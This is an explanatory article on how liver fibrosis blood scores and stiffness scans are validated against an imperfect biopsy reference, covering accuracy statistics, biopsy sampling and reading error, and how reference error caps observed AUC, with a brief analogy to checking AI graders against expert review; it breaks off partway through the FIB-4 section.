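# Validating cheap measurements against costly ones: liver fibrosis tests, biopsy, and the checking of AI evaluations against expert review

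## How a cheap test is checked against a costly one

Liver fibrosis is scarring that follows long-lasting injury to the liver, whether from a hepatitis virus, alcohol or excess fat. Doctors have traditionally measured it by biopsy, in which a doctor uses a needle to take a sliver of liver tissue and a pathologist grades the scarring under a microscope. Biopsy is expensive, often hurts and occasionally kills the patient, so researchers have developed blood tests and scans to use in its place. Before doctors can rely on one of these tests, someone has to compare it with biopsy in the same patients. Those comparisons have revealed faults in biopsy as well as in the tests.

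Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. They would like an expert to judge a model's output, such as a physician assessing a chatbot's medical answer or a software maintainer (someone who looks after a code project and decides which changes go in) reviewing code that a model wrote. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use either an automated grader, usually a language model that scores the output, or a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and check its behaviour. The similarity to liver medicine is an inference from the structure of the two problems, not a finding of either field.

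In both liver fibrosis testing and AI evaluation, the cheap measurement is a proxy and the costly one is the reference standard. Many medical papers call biopsy the "gold standard". In *Imaging Based Methods of Liver Fibrosis Assessment in Viral Hepatitis*, Khallafi and Qureshi (2015) prefer "best" standard because biopsy results can also be wrong.

### Scarring and its stages

An injured liver lays down extracellular matrix, the mesh of material between cells. The liver may then break the mesh down and regenerate, or the injury may persist and the scar build up (Chin, Pavlides and colleagues, 2016, *Non-invasive Markers of Liver Fibrosis*). *Medical liver biopsy* (Boyd, Cain and colleagues, 2019) describes how this build-up looks under the microscope. Scar usually begins in one region, spreads outwards in thin strands, and then links neighbouring structures, which pathologists call bridging.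 In the final stage, cirrhosis, thick bands of scar encircle lumps of liver cells and distort the whole organ.

Pathologists divide this continuous process into stages. METAVIR, one of the two most widely used scales, has five, from F0 (no scarring) to F4 (cirrhosis). *Non-Invasive Tests as a Replacement for Liver Biopsy* defines F2 and above as "significant" fibrosis and F3 and above as "advanced" on this scale. The other widely used scale, Ishak, has seven stages.

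The fibrosis stage matters because it is associated with what happens to the patient. The evidence here is from MASLD, which is fatty liver disease linked to metabolic problems such as obesity and diabetes, and its inflamed form, MASH (papers from before about 2023 call them NAFLD and NASH). *Prospective Study of Outcomes in Adults with Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease* (Sanyal, Van Natta and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,773 adults for a median of four years. Yearly deaths per 100 people were 0.32 at stages F0 to F2, 0.89 at F3 and 1.76 at F4. Only 47 people died, and the difference between F3 and the lower stages could be due to chance. The groups differed much more clearly in signs of liver failure (bleeding from swollen veins, fluid in the belly or confusion), which developed at yearly rates of 0.05, 0.99 and 2.69 per 100 people.

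Risk over longer periods has to be modelled. *Analysis of a Simulation Model to Estimate Long-term Outcomes* estimates that a patient aged 49 has a ten-year risk of dying from liver disease of 1.0% at F2, 4.0% at F3 and 29.3% at F4. Risk was also highest at F4 in the cohort, but the model's F4 figure looks high by comparison. The cohort's rate of liver deaths at F4 was 0.68 per 100 a year, or roughly 7% over a decade if the rate stayed constant. However, that rate is based on five deaths, and cirrhosis tends to get worse with time.

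Stage also decides treatment. The US drug regulator, the FDA, has approved semaglutide for MASH with moderate-to-advanced fibrosis (F2 and F3). As of October 2026, no drug was approved for MASH with compensated cirrhosis (F4), where the liver is badly scarred but still functions, according to Brooks (2026), *Efruxifermin Shows Durable Antifibrotic Response in MASH Through 96 Weeks*. Symptoms are little help in determining a patient's stage, since many people have none until the damage is severe.

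### The needle and its risks

A liver biopsy usually doesn't require an overnight stay. In the standard procedure that Boyd and colleagues describe, the doctor uses ultrasound to choose a path through the skin and cuts out a core of tissue, ideally 20 to 25 mm long, with a needle of 16 gauge or wider. The pathologist wants to see 10 to 12 portal tracts, the small bundles of vessels and bile duct found throughout the liver, and a short core may not contain that many. If a patient's blood clots poorly, the doctor can go in through a vein in the neck to avoid puncturing the liver's outer capsule. After the biopsy, the patient stays in bed under observation. Laboratory staff fix the core in formalin, embed it in paraffin, slice it and stain it to show the scar tissue.

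Estimates of the risks of liver biopsy are similar for serious bleeding but differ for death. Pavlides, Vali and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation of imaging and serum diagnostic biomarkers of steatohepatitis and fibrosis*, the main paper of the LITMUS Imaging Study, report serious bleeding in 0.6% of procedures, death in about 0.1% and pain in 30% to 50%. A 2013 British audit, cited by Boyd and colleagues, found bleeding in 0.4% and death in 0.11%. Thomaides-Brears and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence of Complications from Percutaneous Biopsy in Chronic Liver Disease*, pooled 30 studies covering 64,356 procedures and found major bleeding in 0.48% but death in only 0.01%, about a tenth of the other two estimates. The uncertainty range for that death rate extends to 0.11%, so it doesn't exclude the higher estimates.

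Perspectum, which sells a liver scan, calls the pooled review "our latest study". The company gains commercially if biopsy looks dangerous, so the low death rate is harder to attribute to bias. In *Complications of image-guided liver biopsies*, Graf, Graf and colleagues (2025) counted three deaths among 12,117 biopsies in a large German registry. The registry is less useful than its size suggests because in 98% of the biopsies the doctor was aiming at a lump rather than sampling the liver to stage its scarring.

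Liver biopsy seems to cause serious bleeding in about one patient in 200 and death in somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Those risks may be acceptable for a single worried patient, but not for screening. The FDA estimates that 14.9 million American adults have MASH, and at those rates, giving each of them one biopsy would kill between about 1,500 and 15,000. There are also too few pathologists and recovery beds to biopsy that many people.

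Two kinds of proxy test have replaced many liver biopsies. Blood scores combine routine laboratory results, such as liver enzymes and platelet counts, and often the patient's age, into one number. Stiffness tests send a vibration through the liver and measure its speed, which is higher in scarred tissue because scar is stiff.

### Running the comparison

Because of the spectrum effect, a test's measured accuracy depends on the mix of easy and hard cases among the people recruited. If researchers recruited a group of people with cirrhosis and a group of healthy volunteers, almost any proxy would separate the two, but it would be much less accurate in a clinic full of patients in between. The LITMUS study instead recruited patients consecutively from among those who were having a biopsy anyway.

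Each patient then has both measurements, close enough together that the liver has not changed much. LITMUS allowed up to six months between them, though the gap was far shorter for most patients. The people who read one result must not know the other. A pathologist who has seen a high stiffness reading may lean towards F3 in a doubtful case, which inflates the agreement between the two tests. LITMUS therefore kept its pathologists blind to clinical data and its laboratory and imaging staff blind to the biopsies.

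Next the researchers choose a target, such as advanced fibrosis, and a cut-off above which the proxy counts as positive. They should fix the cut-off beforehand, since choosing it to suit the data will make the proxy look more accurate than it is. Then they cross-tabulate the proxy's results against the reference's. *STARD 2015*, a 30-item checklist for reporting such studies, covers these points. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* includes the intended use of the test, the reference standard, the cut-offs and whether readers were blind. Researchers don't always comply. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* examined 114 radiology papers and found that fewer than a fifth printed the cross-tabulation, which readers may need to recompute the results.

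The table below is invented. It shows 200 patients who have had both a blood score, sorted into three bands, and a biopsy.

| Blood score | Advanced fibrosis on biopsy | No advanced fibrosis on biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Middle | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Low | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Prevalence is the share of the group that has the condition, here 80 of 200, or 40%. If only a high score counts as positive, sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 48 of 80, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 108 of 120, or 90%.

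A doctor interpreting one patient's result needs to read the table by test result instead of by disease status. Of the 60 patients with a positive result, 48 have advanced fibrosis, so the positive predictive value is 80%. Of the 140 with a negative result, 108 do not have advanced fibrosis, so the negative predictive value is 77%.

Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. If middle scores count as positive too, sensitivity rises to 90% (72 of 80) and specificity drops to 60% (72 of 120). The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this trade-off across all cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged, and the area under it equals the probability that a random case scores higher than a random non-case, with ties counting half. The 80 cases and 120 non-cases form 9,600 pairs. The case scores higher in 6,912 of them and ties in 2,016,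 so the AUC is (6,912 + 1,008) / 9,600, or about 0.83. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1. Chin and colleagues label anything from 0.8 to 0.9 "good", but a doctor can't use that label to choose a cut-off.

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would give. It doesn't assume that either rater is correct, which is why researchers use it to compare one pathologist with another. With the high cut-off, the score and the biopsy agree on 48 + 108 = 156 patients, or 78%. The score is positive in 30% of patients and the biopsy in 40%, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.52.

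Some of these figures change with how common the disease is. In a family practice where 5% of people have advanced fibrosis, the same score, with the same 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would flag 60 of the 100 people with advanced fibrosis and 190 of the 1,900 without it in a group of 2,000. The positive predictive value falls from 80% to 24%. Raw agreement rises to 88.5%, but only because nearly everyone is negative on both measurements, while kappa falls to 0.29.

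Pavlides and colleagues warn against extending their findings to primary care, where prevalence is lower, but say that sensitivity, specificity and AUC "remain relevant" there. These measures do not depend arithmetically on prevalence, but applying them in primary care assumes that the cases and non-cases there resemble those in a specialist clinic. The spectrum effect is a reason to doubt that assumption.

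### What the proxy is for

Whether a test's accuracy figures are good enough depends on how the test will be used. The least demanding use is sorting people for further testing. Chin and colleagues describe family doctors using simple blood scores to decide whom to refer, and the British *Quality Standards for the Management of NAFLD* reserves biopsy for patients whose noninvasive tests are inconclusive or disagree. In the invented table, a clinic could send home the 80 patients with low scores, treat the 60 with high scores as having advanced fibrosis, and biopsy only the 60 in the middle. That avoids 140 biopsies but puts 20 patients in the wrong group, including 8 who are sent home with advanced fibrosis. Evidence for this use has to come from patients like those the clinic will sort, and it has to show that the low cutoff misses few cases of advanced fibrosis.

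Replacing biopsy altogether requires stronger evidence, because no second test would catch the proxy's mistakes and the proxy would also have to classify patients in the middle band. Agreement with biopsy is not enough, since patients care about liver failure and death rather than the pathologist's report. Better evidence would show that the proxy predicts those outcomes as well as biopsy does.

A single round of measurements cannot show whether a proxy tracks change over time. Khallafi and Qureshi give the example of patients cured of hepatitis C, whose stiffness readings fall after treatment. The cure removes inflammation, which also stiffens the liver, so part of the fall may not reflect any loss of scar. To validate a proxy for tracking change, researchers need to take both measurements repeatedly and check whether a change in one goes with a change in the other. LITMUS did not test this,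 and Pavlides and colleagues leave it to future studies.

An automated grader could also do any of these jobs, though this is an inference from liver testing. Developers might use one to pick out the answers a physician should read, to replace the physician, or to judge whether each new version of a model improves on the last. A grader good enough to pick out doubtful answers may still be useless for measuring progress.

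### When the two disagree

The table counts every disagreement between the blood score and the biopsy as an error in the blood score, even if the biopsy was wrong. Twelve patients have a high score but no advanced fibrosis on biopsy, which makes them false positives in the table. The score may have been wrong about all of them, or the needle may have sampled a less scarred part of the liver, or the pathologist may have graded as F2 what a colleague would have graded as F3.

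Suppose the biopsy had missed advanced fibrosis in nine of those twelve and was right about everybody else. The group would then contain 111 true non-cases, not 120, and the score's specificity would be 108 of 111, or 97%, but the study would still report 90%. Pavlides and colleagues likewise note of their own biopsies that a marker closer to the true state of the liver than biopsy "would still be penalized" for disagreeing with biopsy. Nobody could tell such a marker from a slightly worse one using the table alone.

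The distortion can also make the proxy look more accurate than it is. This happens when the score and the biopsy tend to misclassify the same patients in the same direction, because the table then counts their shared errors as agreement.

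## Liver biopsy: its errors and the limit they set

A biopsy can be wrong because the needle took tissue that doesn't represent the liver, or because the pathologist misjudged the tissue on the slide. Researchers have measured both kinds of error, mostly by repeating part of the procedure and counting how often the answer changed. Biopsy's error rate limits how accurate any proxy can appear when checked against biopsy.

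### What the needle misses

A needle core contains about one fifty-thousandth of the liver (Guido and Rugge, 2004, *Liver biopsy sampling in chronic viral hepatitis*). Because scarring is uneven, a sample this small can misrepresent the liver as a whole.

In *Sampling variability of liver fibrosis in chronic hepatitis C*, Bedossa, Dargère and Paradis (2003) tested how the length of a biopsy core affects its accuracy. They staged large sections of surgical samples from 17 livers as a reference, then used a computer to divide the image of each section into strips as wide as a biopsy needle. One section could yield more than 500 of these virtual biopsies, which ranged from 2.5 to 200 mm long. The METAVIR stage matched that of the whole section in only 65% of 15 mm strips and 75% of 25 mm strips, and longer strips were little better. Pathologists usually consider 25 mm adequate, but a quarter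 of the strips of that length gave the wrong stage, and this error doesn't include disagreement between readers.

The strips were most accurate for livers at F0 and F4 and least accurate in between. Bedossa and colleagues caution against reading much into this, because an F0 liver can only be staged too high and an F4 liver only too low, while an F2 liver can be staged too high or too low. They also measured the share of each strip that was scar. At 25 mm, the standard deviation of this share was still 45% of the mean, which they thought would be unacceptable in any ordinary laboratory test. Some of that variation comes from their choice of measure. *Digital Pathology Quantification of the Continuum of Cirrhosis Severity* reports a similar figure, 41.4%, for scar area in different biopsies of the same liver, but only 16.7% for a newer digital score.

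Because each strip came from one section, this design can't detect differences between distant parts of the liver. To look for those, Regev and colleagues (2002) took needle samples from both the right and left lobes of 124 people with hepatitis C during the same keyhole procedure, and two pathologists staged the samples blind. The lobes differed by at least one stage in 33.1% of patients, and in 14.5% one lobe showed cirrhosis and the other stage 3, according to *Liver biopsy for assessment of chronic liver diseases*. Mehta, Lau and colleagues (2009), in *Exceeding the limits of liver histology markers*, report that the lobes disagreed about significant fibrosis (F2 or more) in only 12 of the 124 patients, or 10%. This figure is lower because a patient with F3 in one lobe and F4 in the other has significant fibrosis in both.

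Two samples can disagree more often than either one is wrong. If each had an independent 5% chance of landing on the wrong side of the F2 line, the pair would disagree about 10% of the time. The 10% figure therefore suggests that a single biopsy misclassifies about one patient in 20 because of where the needle went. If one lobe really is more scarred than the other, though, the liver may not have a single correct stage.

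Sampling error may be worse in fatty liver disease. Ratziu and colleagues (2005), in *Sampling variability of liver biopsy in nonalcoholic fatty liver disease*, took two samples from each of 51 patients and found that the stage differed in 41%. Seventeen patients had bridging fibrosis in one sample, and six of them had mild fibrosis or none in the other. Inconsistent reading can't explain most of this, because the stage changed less often when a pathologist reread the same slide than when a second sample was taken. However, 41% is at the top of the range for studies of fatty liver disease. *Wedge and needle liver biopsies show discordant histopathology in morbidly obese patients* puts the variation in fibrosis between paired samples at 0 to 40% across such studies. Ratziu's study had only 51 patients, so the underlying rate could be anything from about 29% to 55%.

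Variation this large makes change over time hard to detect. Ratziu, Bugianesi and colleagues (2007) compared the changes reported in published studies of fatty liver disease with the variation expected from sampling alone. For ballooning (swollen liver cells) and the overall grade of disease activity, no study had reported a change larger than that variation.

Small biopsy samples tend to understate fibrosis, so their errors don't cancel out over a large group. In *Impact of liver biopsy size on histological evaluation of chronic viral hepatitis* (2003), Colloredo, Guido and colleagues started with 161 biopsies at least 30 mm long and 1.4 mm wide. They masked part of each one and staged what was left without reference to the first result. The proportion of patients staged as having mild fibrosis rose from 59% with the full core to 68.3% with 15 mm and 80.1% with 10 mm. About a fifth of the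 patients therefore moved into the mild group only because the pathologist saw less tissue. Narrowing the core to 1 mm also lowered the stage, whatever the length. One likely reason is that a pathologist can only record bridging if the sample contains both structures that the scar connects.

These experiments gave pathologists a basis for a minimum sample size. Bedossa and colleagues recommended a sample at least 25 mm long. Colloredo and colleagues recommended a length of 20 mm, a width of 1.4 mm and 11 complete portal tracts, and Guido and Rugge recommended the same length and number of tracts. Boyd and colleagues give a similar target for current practice, 20 to 25 mm and 10 to 12 tracts.

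The recommendations came from viral hepatitis, in which scarring starts around the portal tracts. In fatty liver disease it starts elsewhere, so the same minimum length might not apply. Field, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of liver biopsy size on MASLD fibrosis assessment*, repeated the virtual biopsy experiment on 100 sections from fatty livers, using software to stage the fibrosis, and found much the same minimum. Agreement with the pathologist's stage for the whole section rose from a kappa of 0.61 at 5 mm to 0.72 at 30 mm, levelling off above about 20 mm. Agreement reached only 0.78 even when the software staged the whole section, so most of the disagreement left at 30 mm was not due to length. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the microscope.

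Routine biopsies often fall well short of 20 mm. *Liver biopsy: importance of specimen size* describes 468 biopsies taken in 2009 and 2010 from patients with hepatitis B or C, of which only 39 (8.3%) reached that length.

### When pathologists disagree

Davison, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Suboptimal reliability of liver biopsy evaluation has implications for randomized clinical trials*, compared how three specialist liver pathologists read an unusually large set of biopsies. The 678 biopsies came from EMMINENCE, a trial of a fatty liver drug in which 339 patients each had one biopsy before treatment and another a year later. The pathologists scored digital images of every biopsy without knowing who had received the drug.

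The weighted kappa between readers was 0.484 for fibrosis stage and 0.328 for inflammation. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so a disagreement between F2 and F3 lowers it less than one between F1 and F4. Drug trials depend on a harder question, whether a patient's fibrosis has improved without the inflamed disease getting worse, and the unweighted kappa for that was 0.366. Every patient had entered the trial because one pathologist judged the biopsy eligible, but 46.3% of them were ineligible on at least one of the three readings.

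Individual readers were more consistent with themselves than with each other. One pathologist rescored 400 of the biopsies and reached a kappa of 0.854 for fibrosis, though Davison and colleagues suspect that presenting each patient's two biopsies as a pair inflated this figure. Much of the disagreement between readers therefore seems to arise because they draw the lines between stages in different places, not because they are careless.

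The trial's original pathologist also reread the pre-treatment biopsies, mixed in with the later ones. The second reading was enough better than the first for 16% of patients to count as treatment successes, although the tissue was the same. A successful drug in this field might add 10 to 20 percentage points to the success rate. Davison and colleagues suggest that pressure to enrol patients may have pushed the first readings up, or that the pathologist knew those biopsies all came from untreated patients. Selection alone would produce some of the drop, because patients enter a trial only if their first reading is high enough. The group therefore includes too many patients whose reading was high by chance, and those readings tend to fall the second time. In the researchers' simulations, unreliable reading cut a trial's chance of detecting an effective drug from over 90% to as little as 40%.

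Unreliable biopsies are a convenient explanation for why EMMINENCE missed its biopsy targets. The research network that designed the scoring system reported better agreement, with a kappa for fibrosis of 0.84 on 32 cases and later 0.75 on 446 patients. But results from outside that network are closer to Davison's. Three pathologists reading 65 British biopsies had an average kappa of 0.54, and *Liver biopsy in the real world* reports 0.56 to 0.57 for hospital pathologists against central ones in ordinary care. The type of patient probably matters too, because a trial that selects people by biopsy excludes many of the easy cases, which lowers kappa.

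None of these figures is an error rate. Amrik Shah, a statistician who consults for drug companies, points out in the slides *Liver Biopsy Reads* that two readers who agree on the wrong stage raise kappa too. Measuring biopsy's accuracy directly would require the true stage, and for that, as Poynard, Morra and colleagues (2008), in *Assessment of Liver Fibrosis*, put it, the only perfect standard is the entire liver or at least a sample longer than 100 mm. (Poynard has a financial interest in a blood test that competes with biopsy.)

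Mehta and colleagues therefore assumed that biopsy was between 80% and 90% sensitive and specific for significant fibrosis. They based this range on studies like Regev's and on reports that pathologists agree about 85% of the time on this question. A rough calculation supports the range. If readers' errors are unrelated, 85% agreement implies that each reader is wrong about 8% of the time. Adding the roughly 5% error from needle placement gives 13%, or an accuracy of about 87%. This counts some reading errors twice, because Regev's samples also had to be read, but it leaves out any errors that both readers or both samples share.

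### How biopsy error caps a proxy's score

Mehta and colleagues asked how accurate a proxy of known accuracy would appear if researchers could compare it only with biopsy, whose error rates were also known. Let p be the true prevalence of significant fibrosis. Let Sm and Cm be the proxy's sensitivity and specificity against the true state of the liver (m stands for "marker", their word for a proxy), and Sb and Cb the same for biopsy.

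The patients with a positive biopsy are a mixture. Some have significant fibrosis and biopsy detected it. They make up p·Sb of the whole group, and the proxy flags a share Sm of them. The rest don't have it and biopsy was wrong. They make up (1 − p)(1 − Cb) of the whole group, and the proxy flags a share 1 − Cm of them. The proxy's observed sensitivity is the share of the mixture that it flags:

Observed sensitivity = [p·Sm·Sb + (1 − p)(1 − Cm)(1 − Cb)] / [p·Sb + (1 − p)(1 − Cb)]

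The same reasoning for patients with a negative biopsy gives:

Observed specificity = [p·(1 − Sm)(1 − Sb) + (1 − p)·Cm·Cb] / [p·(1 − Sb) + (1 − p)·Cb]

In their example, the proxy has a true sensitivity of 95% and a true specificity of 70%. Biopsy has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, and prevalence is 30%. Out of 1,000 patients, 300 have significant fibrosis, and biopsy detects 255 of them. It also wrongly labels 70 of the other 700 as having it, so 325 patients have a positive biopsy. The proxy flags 95% of the 255 and 30% of the 70, or about 263 patients. Its observed sensitivity is therefore 263 out of 325, or 81%, so it appears to miss 19% of cases when it really misses 5%. Its observed specificity is 66%.

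A shorter formula for the AUC follows from the same assumptions, although Mehta and colleagues don't give it. The observed AUC is the chance that a random patient with a positive biopsy scores higher on the proxy than a random patient with a negative one. Let PPV and NPV be biopsy's positive and negative predictive values.

- If both biopsies are right, which happens with probability PPV × NPV, the proxy ranks the pair correctly as often as its true AUC.
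- If both are wrong, with probability (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV), the patients are really the other way round, and the chance is 1 minus the true AUC.
- If only one is wrong, the two patients have the same true status and the chance is one half.

Adding these up and simplifying gives:

Observed AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5)(PPV + NPV − 1)

If biopsy is 90% sensitive and 90% specific and prevalence is 40%, its PPV is 0.857 and its NPV is 0.931. A perfect proxy, with a true AUC of 1, would then have a measured AUC against biopsy of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.857 + 0.931 − 1), or about 0.89. The table gives this ceiling for other values.

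| True prevalence | Biopsy 80% sensitive and specific | Biopsy 90% sensitive and specific | Biopsy 95% sensitive and specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 40% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The highest AUC a proxy can reach against biopsy falls as significant fibrosis gets rarer, because false positives then make up more of biopsy's positive results. So when the reference is imperfect, even the AUC depends on prevalence, and the same proxy will have a lower AUC in a clinic where fewer people have significant fibrosis.

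Mehta and colleagues' figures differ slightly from these. At 40% prevalence, they report 0.90 for a nearly perfect proxy (true AUC 0.99) against a 90% biopsy, close to the 0.89 here. Against an 80% biopsy they report 0.76, but the formula gives 0.79. That gap is too big for rounding and may be a slip, since the formula gives 0.76 at a prevalence of 30%. It doesn't affect their argument that published AUCs for blood scores mostly lie between 0.76 and 0.88, the range in which a perfect proxy would fall. They conclude that a perfect proxy "could already exist but not be recognized".

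Under the formula, if biopsy were only 80% sensitive and specific, no proxy could score much above 0.80 except by luck. Some published scores reach 0.88, so either the biopsies in those studies were more accurate than that, or one of the formula's assumptions fails.

The table assumes that biopsy errs equally often in both directions. Colloredo's shortened samples suggest that it doesn't, and Mehta and colleagues say that biopsy is more likely to miss fibrosis than to overstate it. If biopsy were 80% sensitive but 98% specific, the ceiling at 40% prevalence would be 0.92.

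The difference is largest for cirrhosis. Ydreborg, Lisovskaja and colleagues (2014), in *A Novel Fibrosis Index Comprising a Non-Cholesterol Sterol*, built a blood score for cirrhosis that reached an AUC of 0.91 in 278 patients with hepatitis C, 13% of whom had cirrhosis on biopsy. If 13% were the true prevalence and biopsy were 90% sensitive and specific, even a perfect score could reach an AUC of only 0.78. But biopsy probably misses cirrhosis much more often than it falsely indicates it. In one post-mortem study that Bedossa and colleagues cite, a single biopsy detected cirrhosis in 16 of 20 cirrhotic livers. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, a perfect score could reach 0.95, so 0.91 is possible.

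In *Liver biopsy: The best, not the gold standard*, an editorial printed with Mehta's paper, Bedossa and Carrat (2009) note that some proxies have already reached about 0.90 for cirrhosis and suggest that these may be at least as good as biopsy. But 0.90 is the ceiling for significant fibrosis. If the ceiling for cirrhosis is nearer 0.95, those proxies can still improve.

### Errors that biopsy and proxy share

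All of these calculations assume conditional independence, which means that among patients whose livers are in the same true state, the errors of biopsy and the proxy are unrelated. Among patients with significant fibrosis, for example, the proxy must be no more likely to miss those whom biopsy misses than those whom biopsy detects.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have significant fibrosis, and biopsy is 90% sensitive and 90% specific. Biopsy would miss 40 cases and give 60 false positives. A perfect proxy test would disagree with biopsy on those 100 patients, so its sensitivity measured against biopsy would be 86% and its specificity 93%.

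A worse proxy might also miss 40 cases and raise 60 false alarms, getting one patient in ten wrong. If its errors were unrelated to biopsy's, it would appear to have a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 84%. If half of its errors of each kind fell on the same patients as biopsy's, those figures would rise to 88% and 91%. The AUC of a yes-or-no test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so in this second case the proxy's AUC would be 0.90, about the same as the perfect proxy's 0.89.

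Bedossa and Carrat argue that blood scores are especially likely to share biopsy's errors because of how researchers build them. Ydreborg and colleagues, for instance, used a statistical model to search a long list of blood measurements and patient characteristics for the combination that best predicted cirrhosis on biopsy. A score built this way is fitted to biopsy's results, including its errors. According to Bedossa and Carrat, such a score could in theory reach an AUC of 1, and any shortfall is due to the score, not to biopsy. Mehta and colleagues partly agree, writing that shared error could pass for an improvement in accuracy and "probably already occurs".

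Bedossa and Carrat seem to go too far, though, because a score can only reproduce biopsy errors that leave some trace in the data it uses. If the needle lands in an unscarred patch, nothing in the patient's blood reflects that. A flexible enough model can still fit such accidents in the patients used to build it, but not in new patients, which is one reason to test a score on a separate group. Ydreborg and colleagues' score performed well in such a test, with an AUC of 0.90 in 83 other patients, though only eight of them had cirrhosis.

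Testing on new patients doesn't protect against systematic mistakes. Mehta and colleagues list liver fat among the factors that make biopsy less sensitive. Heavier patients tend to have more liver fat, and Ydreborg's score includes body mass index. The model could therefore have learned to rate heavier patients as less scarred than they are, as biopsy does. Nobody has shown that this happened, but testing on the second group couldn't have detected it, because biopsy was the reference there too.

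Bedossa and Carrat say stiffness is different because it is a physical property of the tissue. Researchers use biopsy only to choose the cut-offs between stages, which don't affect the AUC. Mehta's ceiling should therefore fit stiffness readings better than blood scores. But two measurements can have related errors even if neither was fitted to the other. Bedossa and Carrat list fat, swelling and inflammation among the things that alter stiffness, and fat also affects biopsy. If fat raised the stiffness reading and made scar harder for the pathologist to find, the errors would go in opposite directions, and stiffness readings would look even less accurate than the formula predicts.

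Biopsy and every kind of proxy probably make some of their errors on the same borderline patients. The formula assumes that everyone at F2 or above is equally easy to detect, but both tests find a liver that has only just reached F2 harder to classify than a cirrhotic one. Better biopsies may not fix this. In *Intermediate fibrosis staging in hepatitis C*, Chindamo, Nunes-Pannain and colleagues describe the intermediate stages as a problem that neither optimal samples nor expert pathologists overcome. If the errors do overlap, the two tests will agree more often than the formula allows. The true ceiling for significant fibrosis is therefore probably somewhat higher than the one in the table, which would also help to explain the published scores of 0.88.

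### Why the ceiling cannot vindicate a proxy

The formula gives the maker of a mediocre blood score little support for blaming biopsy, because one observed AUC fits several very different proxies. At 40% prevalence, an observed AUC of 0.76 could come from a proxy with a true AUC of 0.94 and a biopsy that is right 80% of the time, or from a proxy with a true AUC of 0.83 and a biopsy that is right 90% of the time. It could also come from a proxy with a true AUC of 0.76 and a biopsy that is always right. If the proxy shares biopsy's errors, its true AUC could be lower still. The ceiling therefore shows only that a disappointing AUC doesn't prove a proxy is bad.

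Mehta and colleagues also overstate their case when they say that biopsy error makes it impossible to tell a perfect proxy from an inadequate one. Their claim is fair for comparisons between studies, where the biopsies and patients differ. But if researchers test two proxies on the same patients, and both have errors unrelated to biopsy's, the better one will still tend to score higher. If biopsy has 80% sensitivity and specificity and prevalence is 40%, the measured AUC would be 0.79 for a perfect proxy and 0.68 for one with a true AUC of 0.80. Biopsy error shrinks the gap from 0.20 to about 0.12, so detecting it takes roughly three times as many patients. If only one of the proxies shares biopsy's errors, however, the worse proxy may score higher.

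Studying more patients won't reveal a proxy's true accuracy either. Researchers need better biopsies or evidence other than biopsy. Mehta and colleagues recommend validating proxies only against samples longer than 30 mm and doing everything possible to reduce reading errors, but they doubt even this would be enough. Some researchers have examined individual patients for whom the proxy and biopsy disagree, and others have used latent class analysis, a statistical method that estimates the errors of several imperfect tests at once. Mehta and colleagues put most weight on following patients for years to see whose liver fails. Bedossa and Carrat think this is feasible for cirrhosis but may be difficult for the early stages.

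## Blood scores: FibroTest, APRI and FIB-4

FibroTest, APRI and FIB-4 are blood scores that researchers fitted to biopsy results and published between 2001 and 2006. Doctors still use all three.

### How researchers build a score

A hospital team in Paris published the score that became FibroTest in 2001. The team took blood from people with hepatitis C on the day of their biopsy and measured 11 substances in it. A pathologist who knew nothing about the patients staged the tissue. The team then used logistic regression, a method that finds the weights that best predict a yes-or-no outcome, here whether the biopsy showed significant fibrosis (F2 or more):

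ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are a patient's measurements, the b's are the weights, and p is the estimated probability of significant fibrosis, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

A measurement that looks useless alone can become informative in a regression with other measurements. Alpha-2 globulin, a group of blood proteins, had an AUC of only 0.51 alone. As the liver scars, one of the group's two main proteins, alpha-2 macroglobulin, rises and the other, haptoglobin, falls. Once the model included macroglobulin separately, total alpha-2 globulin became informative too. The commercial FibroTest combines macroglobulin and haptoglobin with three other blood markers, age and sex.

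The Paris team built the score on 205 patients and tested it on 134 who came later. *Overview of the diagnostic value of biochemical markers of liver fibrosis* (Poynard, Imbert-Bismut and colleagues, 2004) reports an AUC for significant fibrosis of 0.84 in the first group and 0.87 in the second. Accuracy didn't fall in the second group, so the model probably hadn't just fitted chance patterns in the first. But both groups came from the same hospital and had the same pathologist, so the test couldn't show how well the score would work elsewhere. *Meta-analyses of FibroTest diagnostic value in chronic liver disease* (Poynard, Morra and colleagues, 2007) later pooled 30 studies, in which the AUC ranged from 0.53 in 50 dialysis patients to 0.91 in 208 people with alcoholic liver disease.

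APRI, published in 2003, is much simpler. Its developers used 192 people with hepatitis C to build it and 78 to test it. Their best model combined platelets, AST (an enzyme that leaks from injured liver cells) and a second enzyme. Among the 192, it had AUCs of 0.82 for significant fibrosis and 0.92 for cirrhosis. They then reduced it to a ratio of AST to platelets, because AST tends to rise with fibrosis while platelets fall. To calculate APRI, a doctor divides AST by the laboratory's upper limit of normal, multiplies by 100 and divides by the platelet count in billions per litre. With an AST of 45, a limit of 40 and a platelet count of 200, APRI is 0.56.

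Sterling, Lissen and Clumeck and their co-workers introduced FIB-4 in *Development of a simple noninvasive index to predict significant fibrosis in patients* (2006). They analysed the biopsies of 832 people who had both HIV and hepatitis C. FIB-4 came from an alternative model that they found in a further analysis, and it needs only age, platelets and two liver enzymes, AST and ALT:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

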